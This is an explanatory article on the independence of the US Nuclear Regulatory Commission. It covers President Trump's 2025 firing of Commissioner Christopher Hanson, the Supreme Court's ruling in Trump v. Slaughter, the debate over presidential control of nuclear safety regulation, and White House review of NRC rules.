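# The independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the 2025 firing of Commissioner Christopher Hanson

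## How the Commission was protected from politics, and how Hanson was fired

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Five commissioners, together called the Commission, head the agency and decide its rules and major licensing questions by majority vote. For fifty years, no president fired a commissioner. On 13 June 2025, President Donald Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump had first appointed, and gave no reason. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about a different agency, that the president may fire members of at least some such commissions at will.

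### The 1974 split and the rules that came with it

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. In 1954 Congress made commercial reactors possible and told the agency both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a growing number of critics charged that the agency's rules on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act of that year gave licensing and safety regulation to the new NRC and promotion to a separate administration, whose functions later passed to the Department of Energy (DOE).

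The split dealt with a conflict of interest: an agency that wants reactors to succeed has a reason to go easy on them. It did not deal with a president who wants the same thing. For that there are the rules on who may sit on the Commission and how they leave, all of which stand in one section of federal law, the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*:

- Each member serves a five-year term that starts on 1 July. The first five members received terms of one to five years, so that one seat comes open each year, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the remainder of the term.
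- The president appoints members with the consent of the Senate.
- The president may not make appointments that give one party more than three of the five seats.
- At least three members must be present to do business. Each has one vote, and the majority of those present decides.
- The president may remove a member "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Lawyers call the last of these for-cause removal. The clause does not contain the word "only", but the Federal Trade Commission's statute lists the same three grounds, and the Supreme Court had long read those as the only grounds for removal. Under that reading, a president who merely disagrees with a commissioner has to wait for the commissioner's term to end.

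The position of chair never had this protection. Under the same section, the president picks the chair from among the members and can replace that person as chair at any time. The chair is the agency's principal executive officer, in charge of staff and spending. A new president has therefore always been able to change who runs the NRC from day to day but, at least on paper, could not change who votes.

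### The dismissal

Trump appointed Hanson in 2020, and President Joe Biden made him chair in 2021. In 2024 the Senate confirmed him for another term, ending in 2029, with what Behr (2025), in *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*, called a large bipartisan majority. In January 2025 Trump made David Wright, a Republican, chair, and Hanson remained a commissioner. In the following months Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which put independent agencies' significant rules under White House review, and Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules, reorganize and meet licensing deadlines.

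Three weeks after the second order, Trent Morse, deputy director of the White House personnel office, sent Hanson a two-line email just after 6 p.m. on a Friday. Morse told him that his position was "terminated effective immediately" and thanked him for his service. The full text, published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, includes no reason for the firing. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, though one chair resigned under political pressure in 2012.

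Hanson made the dismissal public the following Monday. He wrote that Trump had removed him "without cause, contrary to existing law and longstanding precedent", and that he had spent his five years preparing the agency for change while preserving its independence and bipartisan character. Anna Kelly, a deputy White House press secretary, responded in an email quoted in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*: "All organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction." She added that Trump "reserves the right to remove employees within his own Executive Branch". Kelly did not accuse Hanson of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the three grounds for removal in the statute.

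Others have offered more specific explanations, none of them well supported. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, an account for the trade outlet E&E News, Camacho (2026) writes that Hanson was fired after he "spoke out against cuts to the federal workforce", but quotes nobody in the White House who connects the two events. The conservative site Hot Air, in *Trump Fired Hanson Over a “Conflict of Visions”* (2025), passed on speculation that Trump and Hanson disagreed about the mission of an independent agency. Hanson's statement, which stressed independence, is at least consistent with this. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chair, told Behr that the firing reflected an intent "to abolish the NRC as an independent agency".

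The complaint that the NRC is too slow does not fit Hanson's record well. Republicans in Congress have long blamed the agency's slow and strict reviews for the shortage of new reactors, as NOTUS noted, and Trump made the same complaint about the agency when he signed his nuclear orders in May. But Stephen Burns, another former chair, told Behr that Hanson was already carrying out the streamlining that Congress had ordered in 2024, and many observers credited Hanson with faster licensing during his years as chair.

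Kelly's explanation is probably the best one available, if only because it matches what Trump told other officials he fired. When he fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, he told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege misconduct in her case or in Hanson's.

Members of at least eight agencies sued over their removals. In the days after his dismissal, Hanson had neither sued nor indicated whether he would, according to a trade-press report that the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert reposted as *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike*. It is unclear whether he took legal action later. Camacho, who wrote about the dismissal eight months afterwards, mentions no suit.

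### Who sits on the Commission now

Hanson was removed shortly before Wright's term was due to end. Trump nominated Wright for another term on 16 June, but the Senate did not act until 28 July, so for four weeks the Commission had only three members, the minimum for a quorum. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours more nuclear power, told Behr that a three-member Commission works more slowly when its members come from different parties, because any one of them can deny it a quorum by staying away.

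| Date | Change | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump takes office | 2 | 3 |
| 13 June 2025 | Trump fires Hanson | 2 | 2 |
| 30 June 2025 | Wright's term expires | 1 | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | Wright returns; Annie Caputo resigns | 1 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver join | 3 | 2 |

Annie Caputo's departure is the most disputed of these changes. She was a Republican who had argued for relaxing safety standards she thought excessive, so the administration's programme ought to have suited her. While Wright was off the Commission, Caputo, as its most senior member, took over some of the chair's duties. The day after the Senate reconfirmed Wright, she announced in an internal email that she would resign once he took his oath, citing family reasons.

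Camacho heard a different account from people who knew Caputo. Three of them said she went to the West Wing around the end of June to meet Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the White House personnel director Sergio Gor, and Adam Blake. Blake was the NRC's lead from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in 2025. Gor made it clear that the energy secretary was in charge. Two people with firsthand knowledge said that Caputo largely kept her objections to herself during the meeting but went "ballistic" soon afterwards. Two people also said she had hinted that she felt passed over for the chair, and that she was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her. Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, said that she resigned in "disgust".

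Caputo did not answer Camacho's requests for comment, and all the accounts of the meeting are anonymous. Her motives may well have been mixed. But if the accounts are right, a White House official told a sitting commissioner that the head of the department that promotes nuclear power outranked her. Congress had tried to end that arrangement in 1974.

Nieh and Weaver, both Republicans, restored the Commission to five members. Weaver, who had worked on the NRC's staff for nearly twenty years, took Caputo's seat, as Nuclear News reported in *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026). Nieh must therefore have taken Hanson's. The other members were Wright and two Democrats, Matthew Marzano and Bradley Crowell. In January 2026 Trump made Nieh chair in Wright's place. Nieh was still chair on 18 September, the date of a letter to him published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

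Weaver has since taken the oath again, on 5 June 2026, for a term that runs to 2031. He needed a new term because Caputo's old one, which he had been filling, ended on 30 June. The Senate had confirmed him by 46 votes to 43 in a single vote on a package of nearly fifty nominees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weaver sworn in as commissioner for a new term* (2026).

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

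The for-cause clause depended on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, apparently because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. In 1926, *Myers v. United States* had held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent and had described his power over executive officers in sweeping terms. In Humphrey's case, the justices unanimously held that this rule did not apply to the FTC. A postmaster is purely an executive officer, but the FTC, as the Court then saw it, filled in the details of statutes, which is close to legislating, and heard cases, which is close to judging. Congress could therefore forbid the president to fire its members except for cause. Congress later created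 dozens of agencies with the same protection, including the NRC.

The Supreme Court later questioned the reasoning behind its 1935 rule. In 1988 it remarked that the FTC's powers would by then count as executive "at least to some degree", and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the rule to agencies with new structures.

On 22 May 2025, before Trump fired Hanson, the Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). While the government appealed, the Court suspended the order that had returned Gwynne Wilcox to the National Labor Relations Board. The justices thought the government was likely to show that the board wields considerable executive power. Their interim order settled who held the office during the appeal, but not whether the removal limits were constitutional. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Leadership at the NRC* (2025), nonetheless described the order as a holding that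 the limits were unconstitutional.

Lower courts continued to apply the 1935 rule. On the day Hanson was fired, a federal judge ordered Trump to reinstate three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In July the Supreme Court let Trump remove them, as WAMC reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire 3 Democrats on consumer safety panel* (2025). In September the Court allowed him to keep Slaughter out of the FTC and agreed to hear her case, with three justices dissenting.

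The Supreme Court decided the case on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. He reasoned that the president cannot execute the laws alone, so he needs officers, and that he must be able to dismiss them if he is to answer for what they do. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which debated the question in 1789, and in *Myers*. The FTC issues rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues for penalties in federal court, and the majority considered all three functions executive. At most, what remained of the 1935 decision was the idea that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the rule. Roberts wrote that if anything more was left of the decision, the Court overruled it.

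Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the old rule when it built these agencies. Roberts answered that their independence was partly illusory, because insulating officials from the president does not take them out of politics and often leaves them more beholden to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the decision's consequences. He wondered whether Congress would have given these agencies the power to make rules and judge disputes, as well as enforce the law, had it known that the president would come to control them.

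Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, denied that the Constitution contains any such rule. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress has passed, and presidents have signed, laws creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887. She agreed that accountability to the president matters, but said that continuity and impartiality do too, and that the elected branches are better placed than judges to weigh them. She noted that the president could already influence an agency like the FTC by choosing its chair and through its budget. She listed the NRC among the bodies "now likely to become purely executive agencies" and cited the sections of its statute on membership, terms and removal.

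The same day, the Court made one exception, for the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the Court held 5–4 that for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The majority based its decision on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which it treats as the Federal Reserve's forerunners and which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control.

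### What the ruling means for the NRC

The Court decided only that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. It did not rule on the NRC's removal clause, and Roberts wrote that the majority was not determining "the fate of officials not before us". In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service calls similar clauses at other agencies legally precarious and concludes that members of dozens of commissions "likely now serve at the pleasure of the President".

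For the NRC, that "likely" is close to "certainly". The two removal clauses have the same wording. The majority's test is whether an agency carries out a mandate of Congress against private parties, and the NRC writes binding rules for power companies, grants or refuses their licences and hears contested cases through its licensing boards. The Federal Reserve exception offers little help. To use it, a dismissed commissioner would have to find a founding-era body that regulated something comparable outside the president's control, and the NRC's predecessor dates only from 1946. A court could still make an exception for safety regulators, but nothing in the majority opinion suggests that it should.

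When the Court has struck down a removal clause, it has usually cut out only that clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Roberts described this practice in a footnote but did not apply it, because nobody had asked the Court whether the rest of the statute should stand. The law firm Paul Weiss also notes in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* that the Court left this question open. Unless a later court departs from this practice, the NRC's other protections all remain law: the five-year terms, Senate confirmation, the party limit, the quorum and the majority vote.

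Sotomayor argued that these protections lose much of their force without the removal clause. A fixed term becomes only a maximum. A president can evade a bipartisan requirement by firing everyone from the other party and, in the extreme case, could reduce a commission to its chair.

The NRC's statute prevents a lone chair from transacting the Commission's business, because one member is not a quorum. The Congressional Research Service points out that quorum rules also give the Senate some leverage, since it can refuse to confirm the members an agency needs to act. A president who wants licences issued quickly needs an NRC that can vote.

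No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and three make a quorum. The party limit applies only to appointments, so no rule obliges the president to keep members of the other party or to replace them. Trump could fire the two Democrats, Crowell and Marzano, and the three Republicans could lawfully go on deciding cases as long as all three were present. After Hanson's dismissal, Burns told Behr that people around the agency were already guessing that the remaining Democrats would soon follow him out. Both were still in office in February 2026.

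## Three views of how independent the Commission should be

The president can almost certainly now fire commissioners at will, so the removal clause no longer settles how far they should follow his wishes. The White House, DOE and some reactor startups want the president to direct the Commission. Several former NRC chairs and safety advocates want it to be independent of both politicians and the industry. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute takes a middle position. He thinks politicians have always influenced the Commission, and that what needs protecting is its distance from the industry and the independent judgement of its technical experts. Most people in the debate, whatever their side, want the NRC to license reactors faster.

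### Presidential control

In Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that independent agencies exercise "substantial executive authority" without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the public. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Trump v. Slaughter*, where Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Applied to the NRC, the argument is that five commissioners whom few voters could name can hold up a reactor for years, and voters can't vote them out. If the president controls the commissioners, voters who dislike their decisions can hold the president responsible.

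This argument is harder to apply to nuclear safety, because a bad decision may take years to cause harm. In February 2026, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a private roundtable with former commissioners and senior NRC staff. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. One participant pointed out that if a safety problem emerged under a later president, the officials who had caused it would no longer be in government to answer for it. The objection is fair, but commissioners serve five-year terms, so they too may have left by the time a problem emerges.

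The practical case for presidential control is that the NRC has been too cautious. Trump made this case in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of a "fundamental error": trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of that caution. Other ways of making electricity also carry risks, such as pollution, so not building a reactor can harm people's health too. Trump added that the NRC bills applicants by the hour and therefore earns more from slow reviews. He could also argue that hurrying the NRC makes it obey the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law that requires it to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

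Only two new reactors have both started construction and entered commercial operation since 1978, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Supporters of this view rely on that figure most. In his order, Trump contrasts it with 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 and companies later completed. The administration aims to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

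Officials often cite artificial intelligence as a reason for the hurry. Executive Order 14300 lists it among the energy-intensive industries that reactors could power, and another of Trump's nuclear orders refers to a "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" (Ballotpedia, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, 2025). At an energy conference in June 2026, NRC chair Ho Nieh argued that regulators must license reactors more quickly because power needs are soaring (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026).

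Many of the White House's critics accept that the demand is real. *NRC Reform, The Right Way* (Ahn, Price and Parker, 2025), a commentary for the think tank Third Way, says that the largest data-centre companies need the round-the-clock power that reactors provide, but still calls for restoring the NRC's independence. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* treats AI as a reason to distance the NRC further from the executive. It warns that the Defense and Energy departments, which the NRC must now consult on radiation limits, have an incentive to speed up AI adoption. Rising demand is a good reason to license faster, but it does not follow that the president should control licensing.

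Companies are also divided. One roundtable participant believed that startups not working with the NRC, along with backers who had access to the White House, were behind the May 2025 nuclear orders. The participant thought that TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, which were further along in licensing, were happy with the agency. This is one unnamed person's opinion, but Camacho also reports that prominent venture capitalists who want faster permits have targeted the NRC. Even so, General Matter, a nuclear fuel startup with close ties to the investor Peter Thiel, told him that the agency had been "constructive and engaged".

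### Why so few reactors were built

The practical case depends on regulation being the main reason for the shortage of new reactors. Safety advocates blame cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Camacho that the administration's overhaul was an experiment to test "the tech bros' theory" that overregulation has held nuclear power back.

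The White House's figure is incomplete. Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), all former NRC chairs, count about 50 power reactors that the agency has licensed to operate since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 in their opinion piece *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*. Both numbers can be right if nearly all of those 50 reactors were already under construction by 1978. The NRC let them open, but companies completed few of the projects started later.

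Trump's own order partly supports the critics. It acknowledges that the NRC authorised more reactors after 1978 than the two that entered operation, so something other than a missing permit stopped the rest. The same could happen to reactors permitted now. On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. Dow said the same day that it had not yet decided whether to build them, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*. An earlier boom, which the NRC expected in the 2000s, fell short. Nieh can see an agency building that the NRC needed for it from his office window, and he calls the building a "memorial" to that boom in the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance*.

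The NRC may still bear some responsibility. Strict rules can make a reactor more expensive, and lenders have reason to be wary of a project whose design the regulator may change halfway through. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to restrict such changes. High construction costs may therefore be partly a result of regulation. The unused permits suggest that slow licensing was not the main obstacle, but we can learn little from them about how much the rules added to construction costs.

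### A regulator that can refuse

Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Barack Obama, wrote soon after Executive Order 14215 that an independent regulator is "free from industry and political influence" (quoted in E&E News, *Trump's executive order puts nuclear safety at risk, experts warn*). She and others argue that safety depends on a regulator that can turn down or delay a project, whoever wants it.

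They also argue that the industry needs such a regulator. In July 2025 two former commissioners, Burns and Ostendorff (2025), wrote to Congress with the support of more than two dozen former senior regulators. In *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, Burns and Ostendorff supported greater efficiency but warned that a single serious accident could derail the expansion of nuclear power, as Three Mile Island had set the industry back for years. They objected to giving DOGE and the White House budget office a role in safety rules because neither has much expertise in nuclear regulation.

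Reactor exports give the administration another reason to care about the NRC's independence. A roundtable participant who had been on international missions said that one of the first things American officials ask in other countries is whether the nuclear regulator is truly independent. The State Department's programmes to sell American reactors abroad also draw on the NRC's reputation, since the agency helps buyers set up their own regulators. The participants feared that the United States would lose this advantage, though Bowen and Ponangi report no lost sales.

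The argument for independence most likely to persuade supporters of nuclear power is that a president who can tell the Commission to hurry can also tell it to stop, even without an accident. One participant warned that a future president who disliked nuclear power could rescind the 2025 orders, and that the damage done to the regulator's independence could then "come back to bite the industry".

Lyman's support for the NRC is more surprising, because he has spent years accusing it of favouring the industry. In a June 2025 opinion piece for the trade outlet Utility Dive, he wrote that he objected mainly to the agency's political leadership and trusted its career staff to recognise a bad design. He expected Hanson's dismissal to intimidate the other commissioners and feared that the president would eventually give licences to "his most favored supporters regardless of technical merit".

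*Slaughter* has forced people who hold this view to look for other protections. An essay on the ruling, The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), accepts that the NRC's independence is gone and looks partly to the statutes for protection. The law still requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must interpret such words themselves, without deferring to the agency. A president who can fire a commissioner for insisting on that standard still cannot lawfully order the Commission to ignore it. The essay concedes that courts usually act only after the agency has decided and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess engineers. It also argues, plausibly, that accidents are now more likely unless the industry, insurers and Congress do more, though nobody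 has calculated how much more likely.

### How far the Fukushima comparison goes

Lyman called preserving the NRC in its existing form "the best hope" of avoiding an American disaster like the one at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. A roundtable participant said that before the accident, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, knew that a 16-metre tsunami was a risk, but the regulator took no action. After the meltdowns, the Japanese public lost confidence in nuclear power, and another participant noted that it took years to restart even a quarter of the country's reactors.

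The comparison with Japan fits Hanson's firing poorly, because Japan's regulator was too close to the industry, whereas Hanson was fired by a president. A president does not save money when a power company delays building a sea wall, and voters would blame him for an accident during his term. The Japanese case is a better match for DOE's growing role at the NRC. In 2011 Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as in the United States before 1974.

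Some of the lesson still applies. Under either kind of pressure, a regulator has to impose costs on a project that powerful people want, because of a hazard that may never materialise. A president can also relay companies' requests. Writing in Scientific American, a group of nuclear engineers and former officials called Executive Order 14215 "regulatory capture", a term that usually means control by the regulated industry. The label fits if startups and their investors shaped the White House's demands, as the roundtable participant believed, but less well if Trump wants reactors for his own reasons.

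Fukushima is therefore good evidence that a nuclear regulator must be able to refuse, but much weaker evidence that protection from dismissal makes refusal possible. NRC commissioners had that protection for fifty years, and Lyman still thought their decisions often favoured the industry.

The warning about public trust is hard to test without an accident. Three months after the firing, Ahn and colleagues wrote that public support for nuclear power had reached a new high.

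### Partial independence

In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, written after Hanson's dismissal, Stein argues that both sides misdescribe the agency's past. Presidents have always picked commissioners with policies in mind, such as tightening rules after Fukushima or canceling the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The White House budget office approves the NRC's budget requests. Congress once forced the agency to revoke its policy on risks too small to regulate.

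Stein also recalls Gregory Jaczko, the chair who resigned in 2012. The other four commissioners had complained to Obama's chief of staff that Jaczko was intimidating NRC staff. The White House quietly pressed him to leave instead of firing him, and the problem continued for another seven months.

Stein's most striking evidence is that, since Congress ordered reforms in 2019, commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules sent by the staff. The agency's internal standard is 18 to 60 days, which they met in only 20% of votes. One proposed cybersecurity rule was pending before them from 2017 until the NRC withdrew it in 2025. Stein considers these delays neglect of duty, which would be a lawful ground for removal, and notes that no administration acted on it.

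These numbers show that independence can protect inaction as well as judgement. They do not justify Hanson's dismissal, because they describe the whole Commission and the White House never cited them. They also do not show that safety reviews are slow, because they measure votes on policies and rules, not the staff's work on individual reactors. Firing a commissioner probably makes the delays worse. The Breakthrough Institute (2025), where Stein works, found that a full Commission is almost twice as efficient as one with three members.

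Stein cares most about what happens below the Commission. NRC staff evaluate each reactor largely independently and can formally object when they think a decision is unsafe. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviews applications separately and publishes its advice. The commissioners vote only after these reviews. In Stein's view, the NRC can tolerate a fair amount of political influence on the Commission, as long as political appointees and companies don't interfere with the technical work.

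A president can reach those lower layers too, which weakens this position. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum its statute allows and to limit the committee's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. In July 2026 Democrats objected to a bill that would have further limited the ACRS's role (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). Two months later a House committee unanimously advanced six nuclear bills whose subjects included independent technical review (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). As for the staff, Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that presidents can remove career officials' job protection by reclassifying their posts.

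Stein also writes that presidential influence over the NRC is no more worrying than pressure from Congress. That view was easier to defend before *Slaughter*. Congress can pass laws, cut budgets and hold hearings, but it cannot summarily dismiss a commissioner. A roundtable participant similarly said that politics had intruded on particular issues before, such as Yucca Mountain, but that the present challenge was to the agency's independence in general.

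### Supporters of nuclear power who opposed the firing

Groups that want more reactors were among the first to criticise Hanson's dismissal. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, said that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that "threatens to delay America's nuclear energy expansion". Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, told Utility Dive that undermining the NRC's independence would damage long-term American interests. Weeks earlier, her organisation had praised Trump's nuclear orders, with reservations. Third Way and the Clean Air Task Force, which also support nuclear power, issued statements of concern.

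Most supporters of the NRC's independence were already pressing it to change. Ahn and colleagues want licensing reform to continue under the ADVANCE Act and object to White House review partly because they expect it to slow the agency down. Nine former commissioners, including Burns, asked Congress in June 2025 to abolish a compulsory hearing in reactor licensing, according to Nuclear News' *Former NRC commissioners lend support to efforts to eliminate mandatory hearings* (2025). Dropping the hearing could save three to six months per reactor.

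Nieh maintains that the NRC has lost none of its independence. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this in an interview with Murphy for *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). He said that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He also promised that the NRC would take more than 18 months to review a reactor if safety required it.

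His distinction between policies and decisions is reasonable for a single licence but harder to apply to rules, because a radiation limit is a policy that also determines which reactors qualify for a licence. Nieh's assurance deserves some weight, since he sees the work from inside. But the president can remove him from his post, so he would have reason to say the same thing even if it were untrue.

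### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk to accept for cheaper or cleaner power, and partly about facts, such as whether White House review changes the substance of the NRC's rules. If the review mostly adds delay and redrafting, it resembles the political influence that Stein regards as normal, but if it alters safety requirements, officials with little nuclear expertise are helping to set them. Lyman told Camacho that outsiders cannot judge the degree of influence because the exchanges take place behind a "curtain".

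Another question is whether commissioners can still refuse the White House. Nieh says they can, but a roundtable participant expected them to push back less after Hanson's firing. The best evidence that they can would be a commissioner voting against something the White House clearly wanted and keeping the job.

It is also unclear whether political control is making licensing faster. The administration credits its new leadership and deadlines. Greenwald thinks the NRC was already speeding up under the ADVANCE Act. In July 2025, only weeks after the firing, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve cited construction permits that the agency had issued ahead of schedule.

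## How the White House takes part in writing nuclear safety rules

Until 2025, a nuclear safety rule was final once the Commission voted to adopt it. NRC staff wrote a draft, and the commissioners each voted on it in writing and gave their reasons. If a majority approved, the NRC published the proposal for public comment, revised it and sent it back to the Commission for a final vote. The agency made the votes and the reasons public, according to NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety*.

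Executive Order 14215 added White House review at two points in this process. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, has reviewed cabinet departments' rules under the same procedure since 1993. Trump extended that review to the independent agencies, exempting only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

### White House review, step by step

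Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, explained the new procedure to the agencies when he was OIRA's acting head. For an NRC rule it works like this:

1. The NRC gives OIRA a list of the rules it plans to issue. OIRA decides, usually within ten working days, which of them are "significant". The NRC can publish the rest without further review.
2. The commissioners vote in a closed session on whether to send a significant draft to OIRA.
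3. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, which check it against the law, the president's priorities and the economic analysis. The NRC answers their comments and may revise the draft. OIRA normally has up to 90 days but can take longer.
4. The NRC publishes the proposal and invites public comments, typically for 30 days.
5. The NRC revises the proposal, the commissioners vote again, and OIRA reviews the final version before the NRC can publish it.

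The definition of "significant" covers rules that could affect the economy by $100 million a year and rules that raise new policy issues connected with the president's priorities. Nuclear power is one of those priorities, so OIRA could probably call almost any reactor rule significant. Camacho found that the White House had applied the process even to the annual rule on licence fees and to certificates for storage casks. Clark's definition also covers general guidance, but not decisions on individual reactor licences, so OIRA has no formal part in those decisions.

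Clark told agencies not to release a draft before OIRA had finished reviewing it, unless a statute required them to, and not to share it with Congress. Companies and advocacy groups can ask to meet OIRA about a rule under review, and OIRA publishes the attendees' names and any documents they provide. At the proposal stage, though, these groups are not supposed to have seen the draft when they meet OIRA.

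### If the NRC and OIRA disagree

The NRC told Camacho that the president makes the final decision if the two sides cannot agree. A former official at the Columbia roundtable, whose remarks Bowen and Ponangi summarised, thought instead that the Commission must have the last word on safety. The former official expected the NRC chair to try to settle the matter with the head of the budget office and then take the result back to the other commissioners. The chair cannot force a settlement on them, so the talks would have to continue until a majority agreed. The former official was unsure what would happen in practice, and added that the public would not find out.

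The White House's own guide supports the former official on the legal point. Clark acknowledged that commissioners may have to vote on changes that come out of the review, and asked them to do so in a single final vote. On paper, the president can stop a rule by withholding OIRA's clearance, but he cannot adopt one without a majority of the Commission. If neither side gives way, the existing rule stays in force, so White House review is better suited to blocking new safety requirements than to removing old ones.

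The president also has leverage over NRC commissioners because he can almost certainly fire those who resist. Executive Order 14215 makes his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on all executive branch employees, so NRC lawyers could not officially defend a different reading of a safety statute without permission. The order also lets the budget director stop the NRC from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows, and requires the NRC chair to regularly coordinate policies with three White House offices.

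### What happened to the commissioners' votes

NPR reported in May 2025 that the NRC would publish commissioners' votes only once a rule was final. Nine months later, a roundtable participant expected the public to see the proposed and final rules but no voting record, and said the NRC might treat the written votes as internal deliberations and withhold them for 20 or 25 years.

The NRC's voting procedures for these rules, *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026), are closer to NPR's account. They provide for releasing the voting record, but only "consistent with EO 12866", the order that governs White House review, and they set no release date.

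The commissioners still cast the last, formal vote in public. An NRC transcript shows all five, including the two Democrats, answering "aye" to a final rule that exempts more of the agency's actions from environmental assessments. An "aye" reveals much less than a written vote, which would show what changes a commissioner had wanted and why.

Commissioners can also attach separate views to a rule when the NRC publishes it. Clark told them that, until then, they should publicly discuss only the step they had voted on, such as sending a draft to OIRA, and should not disclose what was in the draft. A commissioner who thinks a draft is unsafe therefore can't explain why in public until the White House has finished reviewing it.

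### The terms of Executive Order 14300

Executive Order 14215 lets the White House review rules the NRC has written. Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register three months later, also directs the NRC on what its rules should contain.

Under the order's best-known terms, the NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. Each period starts at the first required step and may be paused only when the applicant is at fault. The NRC's earlier timetables were not binding. To enforce the new deadlines, Trump ordered a cap on the hourly fees that the agency can recover from applicants, so a slow review would cost the NRC money. The agency can still meet a deadline by refusing a licence, but the order also requires rules under which "a reasonably diligent applicant" can complete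 the process successfully in the time allowed, which makes a refusal harder to justify.

Trump also told the NRC to revise all its regulations and guidance, with proposals due in nine months and final rules by 23 November 2026. A team of at least 20 officials was to draft the revisions. The NRC must do this work with its DOGE team and the White House budget office, which then reviews the result. It must also consult the Defense Department, DOE and the Environmental Protection Agency on radiation limits, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality on environmental reviews.

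Documents seen by ProPublica indicate that leaders of many nuclear startups saw drafts of the May 2025 nuclear orders and had the chance to suggest edits. This gives some support to the roundtable participant's belief that startups were behind the orders, but it does not show which edits, if any, Trump accepted.

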